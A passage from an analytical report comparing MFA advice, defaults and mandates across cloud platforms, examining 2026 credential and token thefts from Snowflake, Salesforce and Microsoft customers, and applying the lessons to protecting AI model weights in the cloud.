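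A contractual requirement can be weaker still. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had required MFA for several years, but administrators could switch the requirement off or exempt particular users. Salesforce announced that it would remove both options from 26 June 2026. By the definitions used for Snowflake, Salesforce's MFA became mandatory only then.

Snowflake has published very little about MFA adoption. In late 2025 it reported "a significant increase in customers adopting multi-factor authentication" over six months, but did not give the size of the increase or the share of users with MFA. It did report that passkeys had become the second most common MFA method and that the number of customers using its Trust Center had grown more than fivefold.

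But most of that increase must have come before the mandate took effect, because Snowflake was only just starting to enforce MFA in Snowsight for existing accounts when it wrote the post. Customers may have been preparing for the deadline, or using the newly released passkeys and authenticator apps. Either would suggest that a platform can influence what customers do before it enforces a requirement.

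| Platform | While MFA was optional | After a default or mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Under 10% of active accounts (2018) | Over 150 million people enrolled automatically (2022) |
| Microsoft, business users | About 9% of users (2020) | 94% of 20 million customers on free plans keep the default |
| GitHub | About 16.5% of active users (2022) | Nearly 95% of contributors who received the requirement (2024) |
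| Snowflake | No published figure | "Significant increase", no figure |

No row compares exactly the same people before and after, but the differences are so large that better measurement would probably not reverse them.

### When MFA was on and thieves got in anyway

In June 2026 attackers used stolen passwords to get into Microsoft business accounts, even though most of the victims had set up MFA. *No (Bad) CAP* (2026), a report by Huntress, a security firm that monitors such accounts, counted more than 81 million login attempts against the firm's customers between 12 and 26 June. The attackers broke into at least 78 accounts in 64 organisations. They seem to have used old leaked passwords that nobody had changed, much like the thieves who stole data from Snowflake's customers in 2024.

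The attackers used an outdated login method called Resource Owner Password Credentials (ROPC), in which a program sends a username and password directly to Microsoft's server and receives an access token. ROPC has no step where the server could show the user an MFA prompt, so a login with a valid password succeeds unless the customer has a rule that blocks it.

Many customers had rules that looked sufficient. On 22 June, the worst day, the attackers got into 30 accounts at 23 businesses. Fifteen of those businesses enforced MFA through Conditional Access, and eight had no MFA policy. Huntress found four kinds of gap in the policies:

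- Some covered only certain applications, such as Microsoft's administration pages, and left out the command-line tool that the attackers were imitating.
- Some covered only certain people, such as administrators.
- Some asked for MFA only from unfamiliar locations, and a location database had wrongly placed the attackers in the United States.
- Two were in a test mode that recorded what the policy would have done without doing it.

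Huntress' follow-up report, *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping*, describes an organisation whose "Block Azure CLI" policy did not block that command-line tool. It also says 55 of the 78 accounts had active policies requiring MFA. The first report counts eight businesses without a policy, but the follow-up counts eight accounts.

Huntress doesn't say how many of the accounts under attack had MFA policies, so its figure of 55 out of 78 victims (about 70%) can't show how much the policies helped. If 70% of the accounts under attack had them, the policies made no difference. If 90% did, and the other 23 victims had no policy, an account with a policy was still about 73% less likely to be compromised. Huntress sells a service for finding and fixing gaps in such policies, which gives it a reason to emphasise them, though it does say that MFA works when customers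 configure it properly.

The case shows that a mandate protects only the login routes it covers. Microsoft had known about this kind of weakness for years. Weinert wrote in 2020 that attacks which try common or leaked passwords on many accounts all came through older login methods, and that organisations which disabled those methods had a 67% lower risk of compromise. Security defaults blocked older methods for that reason. But a customer cannot use security defaults and Conditional Access together, so one that switches to its own rules has to block the older methods itself. Some of the victims may have replaced a simple setting that covered most login routes with more sophisticated rules that missed one.

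Snowflake's own rollout had a similar gap while the company required MFA only in Snowsight, its web interface. The final milestone closes that gap for passwords but not for single sign-on (SSO) or access tokens, and thieves turned to stolen tokens in 2026.

Blocking the attackers' addresses did little to make up for the gaps. The company whose network carried the June attacks cut the attackers off by 2 July, but they soon moved to other networks. By mid-July they were again making roughly 1.5 million attempts a day, according to Huntress.

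### A worked example with 10,000 accounts

Suppose a platform has 10,000 customer accounts, and a thief has one working password for each. The thief tries every password once. An account without MFA always lets the thief in, and an account with MFA does so 1.44% of the time, which is the failure rate in the leaked-password part of Microsoft's 2023 study. If *a* is the share of accounts with MFA, the expected number of break-ins is:

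10,000 × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × 0.0144]

When the platform only advises customers to use MFA, *a* could take almost any value, so the table uses Microsoft's 9% and 41% and Okta's 77% from the surveys above. For a default, it uses 94%, the share of Microsoft's free customers who keep the default settings. A mandate that covers every login route raises *a* to 100%.

| Platform's setting | Share with MFA | Break-ins without MFA | Break-ins despite MFA | Total |
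|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, low uptake | 9% | 9,100 | 13 | 9,113 |
| Advice, medium uptake | 41% | 5,900 | 59 | 5,959 |
| Advice, high uptake | 77% | 2,300 | 111 | 2,411 |
| Default | 94% | 600 | 135 | 735 |
| Mandate on every route | 100% | 0 | 144 | 144 |

Even when customers are unusually diligent, moving from advice to a default prevents about 1,700 break-ins, or 70% of the total. Moving from the default to a mandate prevents another 591, about four-fifths of those that remain.

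These numbers are only illustrative, because real thieves never hold a password for every account and the percentages come from different companies and count different things. The default row may also understate the protection defaults give, since customers sometimes turn a default off to impose stricter rules. The mandate row omits the risk that a thief enrols their own device for a dormant user who never set up MFA.

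The result is more sensitive to how well MFA works. If MFA stopped only half of the attempts, as Google's figure might suggest, there would be 7,950 break-ins with advice at 41% uptake, 5,300 with the default and 5,000 with the mandate. The ranking stays the same, but the mandate adds little to the default. Half is almost certainly too low for attempts that rely on stolen passwords alone.

Gaps in coverage matter even more. If a mandate leaves an old login route open in 30% of accounts, and the thief knows about it, the number of accounts the thief can get into rises from 144 to about 3,100. That is four times as many as under the default with no gaps, and more than under advice with high uptake. If the route is open in every account, as it would be when a mandate covers only the web interface, the thief can get into all 10,000 unless some customers have closed it themselves. If a platform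 has to choose, it should usually make MFA the default on every route rather than mandatory on only one.

### Why one careful customer gains nothing

The platform's setting makes no difference to one of those 10,000 customers if it decided years ago to require MFA from all its staff on every route. Its chance of a break-in is 1.44% whether the platform only advises MFA, turns it on by default or mandates it.

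The customer's own decision to use MFA, on the other hand, removed almost all of its risk. Without MFA, on a platform that only gave advice, the thief would certainly have got in. Diligence was therefore decisive for this customer by the definition above, but negligible for the 10,000 together, because it lowered the expected total by only one.

Defaults protect data more than diligence does across a platform's customers as a whole, though not necessarily for each customer. Platform operators and people who write rules for platforms should care mainly about the overall effect, but a security manager at a single company would be foolish to wait for the platform to act. Microsoft didn't need another company's default to reach the 99.97% coverage with phishing-resistant MFA that it reports in its own environment.

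Even a careful customer depends partly on others. The platform's design affects how much work diligence takes, as it did for Snowflake's administrators before July 2024. A careful company may also have given its records to a supplier whose own account is poorly secured. The people whose call histories and bank details were in the stolen data could not turn on MFA for the companies that held it, such as AT&T. Their only protection was somebody else's diligence or the platform's default. That is a good reason to prefer the default, which doesn't vary from company to company.

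### Lock-outs, cost and customers who relax

The usual objection to mandatory MFA is that people lose their phones and get locked out. CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication* reports that Google had not made MFA a default in 2018 for a similar reason, fearing that the inconvenience would drive users away.

GitHub got fewer requests for help after its mandate, though it had expected more. Support tickets about MFA fell by a third, and account recovery tickets that needed substantial work from staff fell by 54%. GitHub credits the year it spent on preparation. It encouraged people to register more than one method, so that losing a phone would not lock them out, and it asked them to check their settings 28 days after they enrolled. It also automated much of the recovery process, which probably explains much of the 54% drop.

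GitHub's users are software developers, and a hospital or a shop might have a harder time with MFA. Microsoft's consumer account holders are closer to the general public. According to Weinert, the share of them who could recover a lost password without help rose from under 20% to over 90% between 2014 and 2019, while Microsoft was making people register a second factor. A registered phone gives the company another way to recognise the account's owner. Microsoft changed several things in those years, so the second factor may not explain all of the improvement, but given these figures it is hard to argue that MFA must lead to more lock-outs.

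Administrators also fear breaking something for everybody at once. Huntress says almost any IT team will give this as its reason for leaving controls off. It reports that over half of its recommended controls were missing in 60% of the more than 12,000 customer environments it examined. It recommends running each new rule in test mode for about two weeks and listing the people the rule would have blocked. That seems sensible as long as somebody then turns the rule on, which two of the businesses in the June attacks never did.

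MFA also takes time. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) cites a study of two universities, which found that logging in with a second factor can add up to a significant number of working hours. If it takes ten seconds a day, a person with 220 working days spends about 37 minutes a year on it, and a company with 1,000 such users loses roughly 610 hours. Every customer's users lose time this way, including at the many companies that thieves would never have attacked. But 610 hours of work is worth little compared with the $10 million that Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay over its Snowflake breach.

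Platforms can reduce the burden by choosing better authentication methods. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) explains that Microsoft began moving business users from text messages and phone calls to passkeys on 1 September 2026, and plans to stop providing text and voice codes itself by 1 February 2027. Microsoft (2026) says that passkeys cost nothing extra, while customers who need to keep text or voice codes will have to arrange them with an outside telecom provider. Customers therefore have to do extra work to use the less safe method instead of the default.

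It is harder to test the objection that customers may pay less attention to security in general if the platform takes care of passwords. Nobody seems to have measured this well, at Snowflake or elsewhere. The little evidence from Microsoft suggests the opposite, since many of the customers who stopped using its defaults did so to set up more elaborate rules.

Customers would have to relax their own precautions drastically to cancel the mandate's benefit against stolen passwords. In the worked example, MFA under a mandate would have to fail about 60% of the time, instead of 1.44%, before the mandate did no better than advice with medium uptake. Customers who became a little careless about choosing passwords or replacing old ones would not raise the failure rate nearly that much.

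The greater danger is that customers think the mandate covers more than it does. A company could read that Snowflake now requires MFA and assume its staff are safe, even though they log in through an identity system that requires only a password. Several of the organisations in the June attacks made this kind of mistake about their own policies. Snowflake could reduce the risk by showing each administrator which login routes, including those through SSO, still work without a second factor. For SSO logins, the customer's identity system would need to report whether it had required one.

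## Thefts from Snowflake customers in 2026

In April 2026 thieves again took data from Snowflake customers, this time using access tokens, copied from a vendor, instead of passwords. In October someone who had broken into systems used by the fashion retailer ASOS claimed to have entered a Snowflake account, but nobody has confirmed that. By April Snowflake required a second factor for password logins to Snowsight, and by October it was close to requiring one in every tool, so both incidents are useful tests of the new settings.

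### Anodot, April 2026

Anodot sells software that monitors a company's business data and raises an alert when something looks unusual. The software needs standing access to that data, so Anodot held tokens for its customers' accounts with Snowflake and other cloud services. Thieves stole those tokens and used them to read the customers' data.

On 4 April, Anodot reported broad outages in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services, according to *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026). By 7 April, the news site BleepingComputer was reporting thefts from more than a dozen of Anodot's customers. Cardiet gives no cause for the outages. The attack may have caused them, or somebody may have shut off the connections.

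Most of the thefts were from Snowflake accounts, according to RH-ISAC's alert *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot*. RH-ISAC is an American group through which retailers and hotels share security information. Snowflake said it had seen unusual activity affecting a small number of customers, all linked to one outside integration. It locked the accounts that might be affected, told their owners and gave them guidance. It also said the attacks involved no vulnerability or compromise of its own systems. That is credible, because the thieves had valid tokens and used the same method on other companies' platforms.

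An early report, CISO Whisperer's *Snowflake Customers Hit in Data Theft Attacks After SaaS Integrator Breach*, blamed a break-in at Babel Street, an American data analytics firm, rather than at Anodot. This was almost certainly a mistake. Two of Anodot's customers, the video company Vimeo and the payments company Payoneer, named Anodot in their statements, as did the same blog in *Video Service Vimeo Confirms Anodot Breach Exposed User Data* (2026).

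### What the victims confirmed

Vimeo gave the clearest confirmation. In a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *ShinyHunters exploit Anodot incident to target Vimeo*, it said that an intruder had accessed user and customer data "as a result of the Anodot breach". The databases mainly held technical data, video titles and metadata, along with some customers' email addresses. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) puts the number of addresses at about 119,000 and adds that the attackers released more than 106GB of data after ransom talks reportedly failed.

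There is less evidence about Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) calls the company a confirmed victim and says the attackers reached internal analytics data. AlgeriaTech's *One Breach, Dozens of Victims* cites a report that Rockstar had confirmed the hack. ShinyHunters, the extortion group that claimed the campaign, named Rockstar on its leak site by 11 April and set a deadline of 14 April. Cardiet says part of the data leaked after the deadline.

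Neither case is firmly established as a theft from Snowflake. Anodot's tokens gave access to several cloud services, and ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026) reported that the attackers said they reached Vimeo's data through both Snowflake and Google's BigQuery. Snowflake confirmed that some of its customers were affected, but it doesn't seem to have named them.

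The attackers' other claims need more caution:

- ShinyHunters said it had stolen data from dozens of companies. Press reports put the number at more than a dozen.
- It said it had been inside Anodot's systems for some time before the thefts.
- It linked a theft from the fashion brand Zara to Anodot and published a terabyte of data that allegedly included 95 million support ticket records. Have I Been Pwned's *Zara Data Breach* found 197,000 different email addresses in the data. Zara's parent company, Inditex, said that the incident did not affect passwords or payment information.

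The Zara data appears to be real, but the only evidence of how it left the company is the group's own claim. Payoneer said that it knew about the incident at Anodot and that its own review had found no effect on the company.

### Why no MFA milestone covers a stolen token

When the thefts became public, Snowflake had finished only the first of its three milestones. Finishing the rollout early would not have helped prevent the thefts.

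All three milestones concern password logins, and a token works without a password or an authentication code. Even if Snowflake had completed the schedule by March, the tokens stolen from Anodot would still have worked in April.

RH-ISAC's advice after the thefts included MFA, particularly for accounts that outside integrations could reach. MFA is worth having on those accounts, but it would not have stopped this attack. Cardiet, of the security company Vectra AI, is right that the usual advice from 2024 does not fully cover this route, but she goes too far in saying that only the vendor can replace such tokens. A customer may need the vendor's help to set up a new connection, but it can cut off the old one itself, as Vimeo did when it disabled all its Anodot credentials and removed the integration.

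Thieves had already used tokens in 2024. Cardiet quotes one of them boasting, after victims had secured their accounts, "I can still run commands because I have the 'masterToken'". She attributes the message to an account operated by Connor Riley Moucka, who has since pleaded guilty. The 2024 thieves logged in with passwords and then used tokens to keep their access, so a second factor would have stopped most of them before they got the tokens. In 2026 the thieves had tokens from the start and never had to log in.

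Two other Snowflake rules did apply in April, but how much they could have helped depends on what kind of token Anodot held. Nobody seems to have published that detail. A programmatic access token needed a network policy unless the customer had waived the requirement, while restricting an OAuth token was optional. Snowflake was also blocking suspicious IP addresses, but the thieves may have used one with no history of abuse.

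### How Okta kept out the Salesloft Drift thieves

The best evidence that a network restriction can stop thieves from using a stolen token comes from a theft eight months earlier that mainly affected Salesforce customers. In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chatbot and marketing tool owned by the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records about their own customers.

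The thieves used the tokens to search those records for other secrets. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, they extracted Amazon access keys, user passwords and Snowflake tokens, then deleted the query jobs to hide what they had done. MFA did not stop them, for the same reason it could not stop the Anodot thieves. There appears to be no public evidence that they later used the Snowflake tokens.

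In August 2025, Snowflake already required a network policy for programmatic access tokens by default, but customers could not yet attach a network policy to an integration for OAuth tokens from an outside server.

Okta, which sells login systems, was also a Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company checked its logs after learning of the thefts and found attempts to open its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token. The findings matched the signs of the attack that Google's Mandiant had published. The attempts failed because they came from an IP address that Okta had not approved. Okta called this restriction "the single most important control that prevented this breach".

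This is the company's own account, and Okta sells products that restrict logins in similar ways. But it describes a specific attempt and explains why it failed, and there is little reason to doubt it.

Cyber Daily reported a different outcome at Tanium, which sells security and systems management software. Tanium disclosed that the thieves had obtained its credentials from Drift and had limited access to its Salesforce data. The data was mostly ordinary business contact details. Tanium and Okta used the same vendor and platform. They may have differed in other ways, but judging by Okta's account, its address list is the obvious explanation for the different outcome.

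Without the restriction, the attempted theft from Okta would probably have succeeded. Salesforce offered the control but had not required it, so Okta's decision to use it is the strongest example of customer diligence in any of these incidents.

Okta said it took "significant effort" to set up the restrictions for people and programs, which included putting every employee on a company VPN with fixed IP addresses. Restricting only a vendor's token should be much easier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out that Drift had published the addresses it connected from before the thefts, so a customer could have copied them into Salesforce without investigating its own network.

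Even so, the thieves compromised business applications at more than 700 organisations. Some may have lacked the staff to set up an address list, and others may never have thought of a chatbot as a way into their customer records. Okta's success is therefore also an argument for better defaults. If a vendor publishes its addresses, a platform that can enforce them could apply the list when a customer first connects the vendor.

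Okta reports that the same controls protected it in October 2025, when thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connected to Salesforce. Okta describes no failed attempt in that case, so the thieves may not have tried its token. This makes the Gainsight case weaker evidence than the Drift case that the controls work.

### Whether the same control would have worked at Anodot

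If the thieves used the tokens from their own computers, customers could probably have blocked them by attaching a network policy to Anodot's user or integration and allowing only Anodot's IP addresses.

The policy would not have stopped the thieves if they had run their queries from Anodot's own servers, because the queries would have come from an approved address. This is possible, since ShinyHunters claimed to have had access to Anodot for a long time. But accounts of the campaign describe thieves stealing tokens and using them elsewhere, which fits the Drift pattern better.

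Okta also recommends tokens that work only for the program they were issued to. In one version, DPoP, the program uses a private key to prove that it is the rightful holder each time it presents the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't do this, so the method would protect a customer even when a vendor's addresses keep changing. However, the vendor has to store the private key, and an intruder deep inside its systems might be able to copy that too.

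Making tokens expire sooner would have helped less. AlgeriaTech recommends replacing vendors' tokens at least every 90 days, which limits how long a stolen token works. But if ShinyHunters really had been inside Anodot for some time, it could have copied each new token as it arrived.

Customers could also have limited the data exposed to theft. A service that looks for unusual changes in business figures can usually work with totals and technical records. If Vimeo had kept email addresses out of the databases that Anodot could read, the thieves would probably have taken only video titles and technical data. Limiting data in this way doesn't require predicting where an attacker will connect from, but someone has to decide which fields each vendor needs.

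Cardiet favours monitoring each program's normal behaviour and raising an alarm when several things change at once, such as how much data it reads and when it connects. Her employer sells this kind of monitoring. The campaign provides some support for her view, since the attackers also tried to use the stolen tokens against Salesforce and were detected before they succeeded. ShinyHunters credited AI detection with blocking them. Monitoring is a useful second line of defence, but an alarm may come after a program has copied a large table, whereas an address list refuses the first connection.

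### ASOS, October 2026

On the morning of 6 October 2026, ASOS customers received a push notification that ASOS had not authorised. The sender addressed it to the retailer's data protection officer and IT team, claimed to have broken into a Snowflake account, and asked the company to make contact. Poireault (2026) reported the claim that day in *ASOS Customers Sent “Hacked” Message Amid Suspected Snowflake Breach*.

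Two days later, ASOS said the attacker had impersonated a trusted contact to get an employee's login details and had used them to access information on "certain third-party platforms used by ASOS" (Poireault, 2026, *ASOS Confirms Data Breach Linked to Stolen Employee Credentials*). *ASOS Confirms Cyberattack, Data Breach* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one was a communication platform that stored names and contact details. Access to such a platform explains how the attacker could send a notification that looked genuine.

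Snowflake investigated and said it had found no compromise of its platform, much as it had said about the 2024 thefts. This doesn't rule out a login to a customer's account with valid credentials, which Snowflake would not count as a compromise of its platform.

The attacker then told the BBC more specifically that the data came from ASOS's account with Simon AI, a marketing service. Simon AI advertises its work with ASOS and builds its product on Snowflake's AI tools. A researcher at the security firm Malwarebytes suggested that this might indirectly explain the mention of Snowflake. This plausibly reconciles the attacker's two claims, but ASOS does not seem to have confirmed either.

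The extent of the theft is also partly in dispute. The attacker sent the BBC a sample that went beyond basic contact details and included customers' searches on the ASOS website. The BBC did not say whether experts had checked that the sample was genuine. In early October, the UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, repeated only the company's own statement in *Incident affecting ASOS customers*. ASOS had said that names and contact details may have been accessed and that it did not believe payment card information or passwords were affected.

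Outside experts had finished their investigation by 5 November, when ASOS published its annual results. *Asos swings to £93.5m operating profit as cyber incident trims trading* (Wraight, 2026) reports that they found an unauthorised party had accessed "some basic customer data", but its account of the findings doesn't name a platform. ASOS put the cost at about 2% to 4% of the value of goods sold since the incident. Part of that cost came from pausing some of its marketing as a precaution.

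So it is established that someone tricked an employee out of login details and reached customer data through outside platforms. It is not established that any of the data came from Snowflake. If some of it did, the rules in force on 6 October would have depended on the route:

| Possible route | Snowflake's rule that day | What could have stopped the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake password in Snowsight | Second factor required for people | The required second factor, unless the employee gave up a code too |
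| Snowflake password in another tool | Second factor required for new users, and for everyone once the account reached its final date | A second factor, required by Snowflake or by ASOS |
| SSO | No second factor required by Snowflake | A passkey required by ASOS's identity system |
| Employee's login to Simon AI | None for that login | A passkey required by Simon AI or by ASOS's identity system |

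A passkey would be safer than a code on any of these routes because it works only on the real website and an employee can't read it out to someone who sounds like a colleague. ASOS has not said whether a second factor protected the stolen login, so MFA may have been missing or the attacker may have got past it.

If the attacker did use Simon AI, even a strict Snowflake network policy might have been useless. The attacker would have logged in to Simon AI's website, and Simon AI's software would have fetched the data from its usual address. The Okta defence works against a token taken out of a vendor's systems, but not against someone using the vendor's product through an employee's account.

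### Did the mandate push attackers elsewhere?

Attackers may have moved from stolen passwords to stolen tokens because Snowflake's mandate kept them from getting in with a password alone. Or the mandate may have closed only one of several routes they were already using, in which case token theft would have become a problem anyway.

The first reading has some support. Cardiet calls the Anodot campaign the second major data theft connected with Snowflake in two years, the first being the password campaign of 2024. If passwords were still as useful against Snowflake accounts as in 2024, we would expect another campaign like that one. But Snowflake had also begun disabling leaked passwords, many customers had presumably tightened their own settings, and the police had arrested two of the main suspects. Any of these could explain part of the lack of another major password campaign.

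The timing favours the second reading. The Drift thefts took place in August 2025, about two months before Snowflake began enforcing MFA by default on existing accounts, and mostly hit another company's platform. AlgeriaTech cites a report by the security company Vorlon in which 27.4% of organisations had suffered a breach through OAuth tokens or similar keys during 2025. The figure is second-hand and its sample may be unrepresentative, but even a much lower one would mean attackers were using this route widely before Snowflake's mandate could have pushed them to it.

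In April 2026, existing users could also still connect from outside tools with only a password unless their employer required more. An attacker who could not get in through Snowsight could have tried one of those tools before going to the trouble of breaking into a vendor. Tokens were also attractive because one break-in at Drift gave access to more than 700 organisations, over four times the number that Mandiant and Snowflake notified in 2024.

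It is unclear whether the same attackers moved from one method to the other. Okta attributes the 2024 password thefts to the people behind the Drift and Gainsight thefts. Cardiet, however, describes ShinyHunters as a name that several separate teams use, and says that two groups Google tracks were phoning companies' staff in January 2026 to trick them into giving up their SSO logins. If she is right, different criminals were using different methods at the same time, and Snowflake's security changes need not have caused the shift.

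This evidence suggests that the mandate blocked one of several ways into customer accounts. Blocking that one was still worthwhile because it was the easiest. Anyone could buy an old password and try it, but an attacker had to break into Anodot before stealing its tokens.

### What data would settle it

Snowflake could test the first half of the question with its own records. It moved groups of accounts to the second and third milestones at different times, so on many days some customers had the new rules and similar customers did not. If break-ins with stolen passwords fell in each group soon after it moved, and not before, the mandate would be the likely cause. Snowflake would have to leave out customers that had already written their own MFA policies and separately count those that took extensions.

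The same comparison would be weak evidence of whether attackers switched to stealing tokens, because a thief who breaks into a vendor gets tokens for whichever customers the vendor has, including those that have not yet reached their milestone. A better test would compare token thefts from Snowflake customers with those from customers of similar platforms whose MFA rules had not changed.

Suppose Snowflake's customers suffered 100 break-ins with passwords and 20 with tokens in the year before the mandate, and 5 and 50 in the year after. These numbers are invented. The total would have fallen from 120 to 55, but the 30 extra token thefts could mean two things:

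- If token thefts rose by the same 150% on the other platforms, the mandate probably pushed few attackers towards tokens. It would have prevented up to 95 password break-ins, while token thefts grew for other reasons.
- If token thefts stayed level elsewhere, the mandate might have caused all 30. Its net benefit would then be about 65 break-ins.

The mandate would be worth having in both cases, but restrictions on tokens would be much more urgent in the second. The amount of data taken in each theft would also matter, since a vendor's token may give access to only a few technical tables or to a company's entire customer list.

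Snowflake could also publish the share of vendors' tokens that work only from a short list of addresses, without identifying any victims. Companies could then judge how many Snowflake customers have the protection that Okta had, and how many would depend on the vendor keeping its tokens safe.

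## What carries over to model weights in the cloud

The 2024 Snowflake thefts are only an analogy for the theft of model weights. There is no public sign that the thieves took any weights, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists only personal and financial records among the stolen data.

An AI developer that keeps weights in a rented cloud depends on logins and settings much as Snowflake's customers did, so some of the evidence about defaults should carry over. That evidence applies less directly to weights because programs, rather than people, read them most of the time, and because the most valuable weights belong to a few companies that face unusually capable attackers.

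### Where weights sit and who reads them

Developers usually keep weights in object storage, a cloud service such as Amazon S3 that holds files in containers called buckets and sends them to anyone with permission. During training, a cluster of machines with AI chips regularly saves the unfinished model to a bucket. Another cluster later loads the finished weights into memory to answer users' requests.

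People start these jobs, but the programs have their own credentials for reading and writing the files. Researchers also work with weights when they fine-tune a model, or train it further on narrower data. The American research organisation RAND lists five settings that need protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024): training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation. Each setting may add another copy of the weights and another set of credentials. RAND points out that most uses don't need free access to the whole file, so a developer can give people and programs narrower ways to use the model.

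A thief with one copy of a model's weights can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer can replace its passwords after the theft, but it cannot alter or switch off the stolen copy. The thief also avoids the main expense, which is training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

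RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both seem to have leaked through people with legitimate access, so stricter login settings would probably not have prevented either leak.

Copying the weights is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so copying the whole model takes about 27 minutes. The 2024 thieves had more than five weeks before Snowflake noticed them.

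### What the large clouds now require

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud now ask for MFA from at least some of the people who administer customers' accounts.

| Cloud | Who needs MFA | From | Main exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Anyone using the web portal, and anyone making changes through other tools | October 2024 for the portal, October 2025 for other tools | Programs' own identities, reading through other tools, government clouds | Mandatory |
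| Google Cloud | People who open the web console | May 2025 for personal accounts, 20 October 2026 for most companies' password users | Programs, SSO users | Default for companies |
| AWS | The root user of each account | May 2024 to June 2025, by type of account | Programs and all other users | Mandatory |

Microsoft does not let customers opt out of mandatory MFA, though they could postpone the second stage until 1 July 2026. In that stage, Azure requires MFA only to create, change or delete something. A person can still sign in to the command-line tool with a password alone, and the attackers who broke into Microsoft business accounts in June 2026 imitated that tool.

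The exemption for reading is unfortunate, since a thief only has to read weights to steal them. But ending it would not prevent such thefts, because Microsoft applies the rule only to requests sent to Azure's management service, and stored files are read through a separate storage service.

Google's requirement has a similar boundary. Google Cloud says it covers the control plane, the tools for managing a cloud account, but not the data plane, where applications run. It doesn't cover programs' identities either. In June 2026 Google Cloud set a date of 15 September for companies with password users, and later moved it to 20 October. Most of these companies can take another 90 days, and any of them can opt out, so this is a default by the definitions used for Snowflake. The date for SSO users is still "to be announced", although ITPro's *Google Cloud will make MFA mandatory by the end of 2025*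 reported that Google had planned to include them by the end of 2025.

Amazon requires MFA only for the root user, the identity that owns an account and can do anything in it. AWS (2025) completed the requirement in June 2025 by extending it to member accounts, the subsidiary accounts of a larger organisation. Arynn Crow had explained on AWS's security blog that this step would apply to customers who did not already manage root access centrally. AWS describes MFA for ordinary users as something a customer can enable, so a researcher whose login can read a bucket of weights may need only a password.

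The big cloud providers also keep new storage closed to the public unless a customer opens it. Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023. This protects well against a thief who has no credentials and searches for open buckets, but it makes no difference to one with a valid key.

| What the thief has | Cloud setting that applies | Would it stop the thief? |
|---|---|---|
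| No credentials | Storage private by default | Yes, unless the customer has opened the bucket |
| An Azure administrator's password | MFA for the portal and for changes | Usually |
| The password of a Google Cloud SSO user | None yet | Only if the customer's identity system asks for a second factor |
| The password of an ordinary AWS user | None | Only if the customer requires MFA |
| A program's key | None of these | No |

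MFA for administrators still gives weights some indirect protection, because a thief who controls an administrator's login could create a new key or give an outside account permission to read the bucket. But a thief who has already stolen a working key doesn't need the login.

### What the LiteLLM thefts show about programs' keys

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a company's programs use AI models from many providers through one interface, so the servers that run it tend to hold valuable keys. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 through Trivy, a security scanner the group had tampered with. LiteLLM's automated systems downloaded the altered scanner, and the attackers then published malicious versions of LiteLLM.

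The malware copied cloud keys, tokens for publishing software, and tokens for Kubernetes, which many developers use to run their clusters. The scale became public in August, when the security firm CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. Hudson Rock, the firm that took down its allegation against Snowflake in 2024, then supported the finding from its own copy of the data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says more cautiously that the releases may have exposed these credentials. Like Mandiant's 165 Snowflake customers, the 2,500 organisations are at risk, but thieves may have used the keys of only a few.

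None of the clouds' MFA rules would have made the stolen keys useless, because the keys, like the tokens stolen from Anodot, work without a second factor. Many owners were also slow to replace their keys. TechRadar reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them nearly five months after the theft and found that they still worked, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

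In October 2026 LiteLLM suffered a second compromise, which is an even better test because it involved a login that had already passed a second factor. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On 27 May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not revoke the key.
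2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub access token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
3. The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers with permission to maintain the software.
4. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

GitHub treats such tokens as proof that the user has completed MFA, and it did not ask for it again before sensitive changes. LiteLLM normally also required releases to be approved from an account locked to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule the same week so that any two engineers could issue a release. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

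The poisoned version was available on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for under two hours. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in that period, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach, apparently to run AI services at the victims' expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in, and there appears to be no public report of anyone using credentials from either attack to copy weights.

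Even developers with no stored keys were exposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that on cloud machines the malware also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. Keyless methods such as workload identity federation can rely on the same service. Temporary credentials usually expire within hours, but a prepared thief can copy a 2-terabyte model well before then if the machine has permission to read it.

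### Smaller developers and model-hosting platforms

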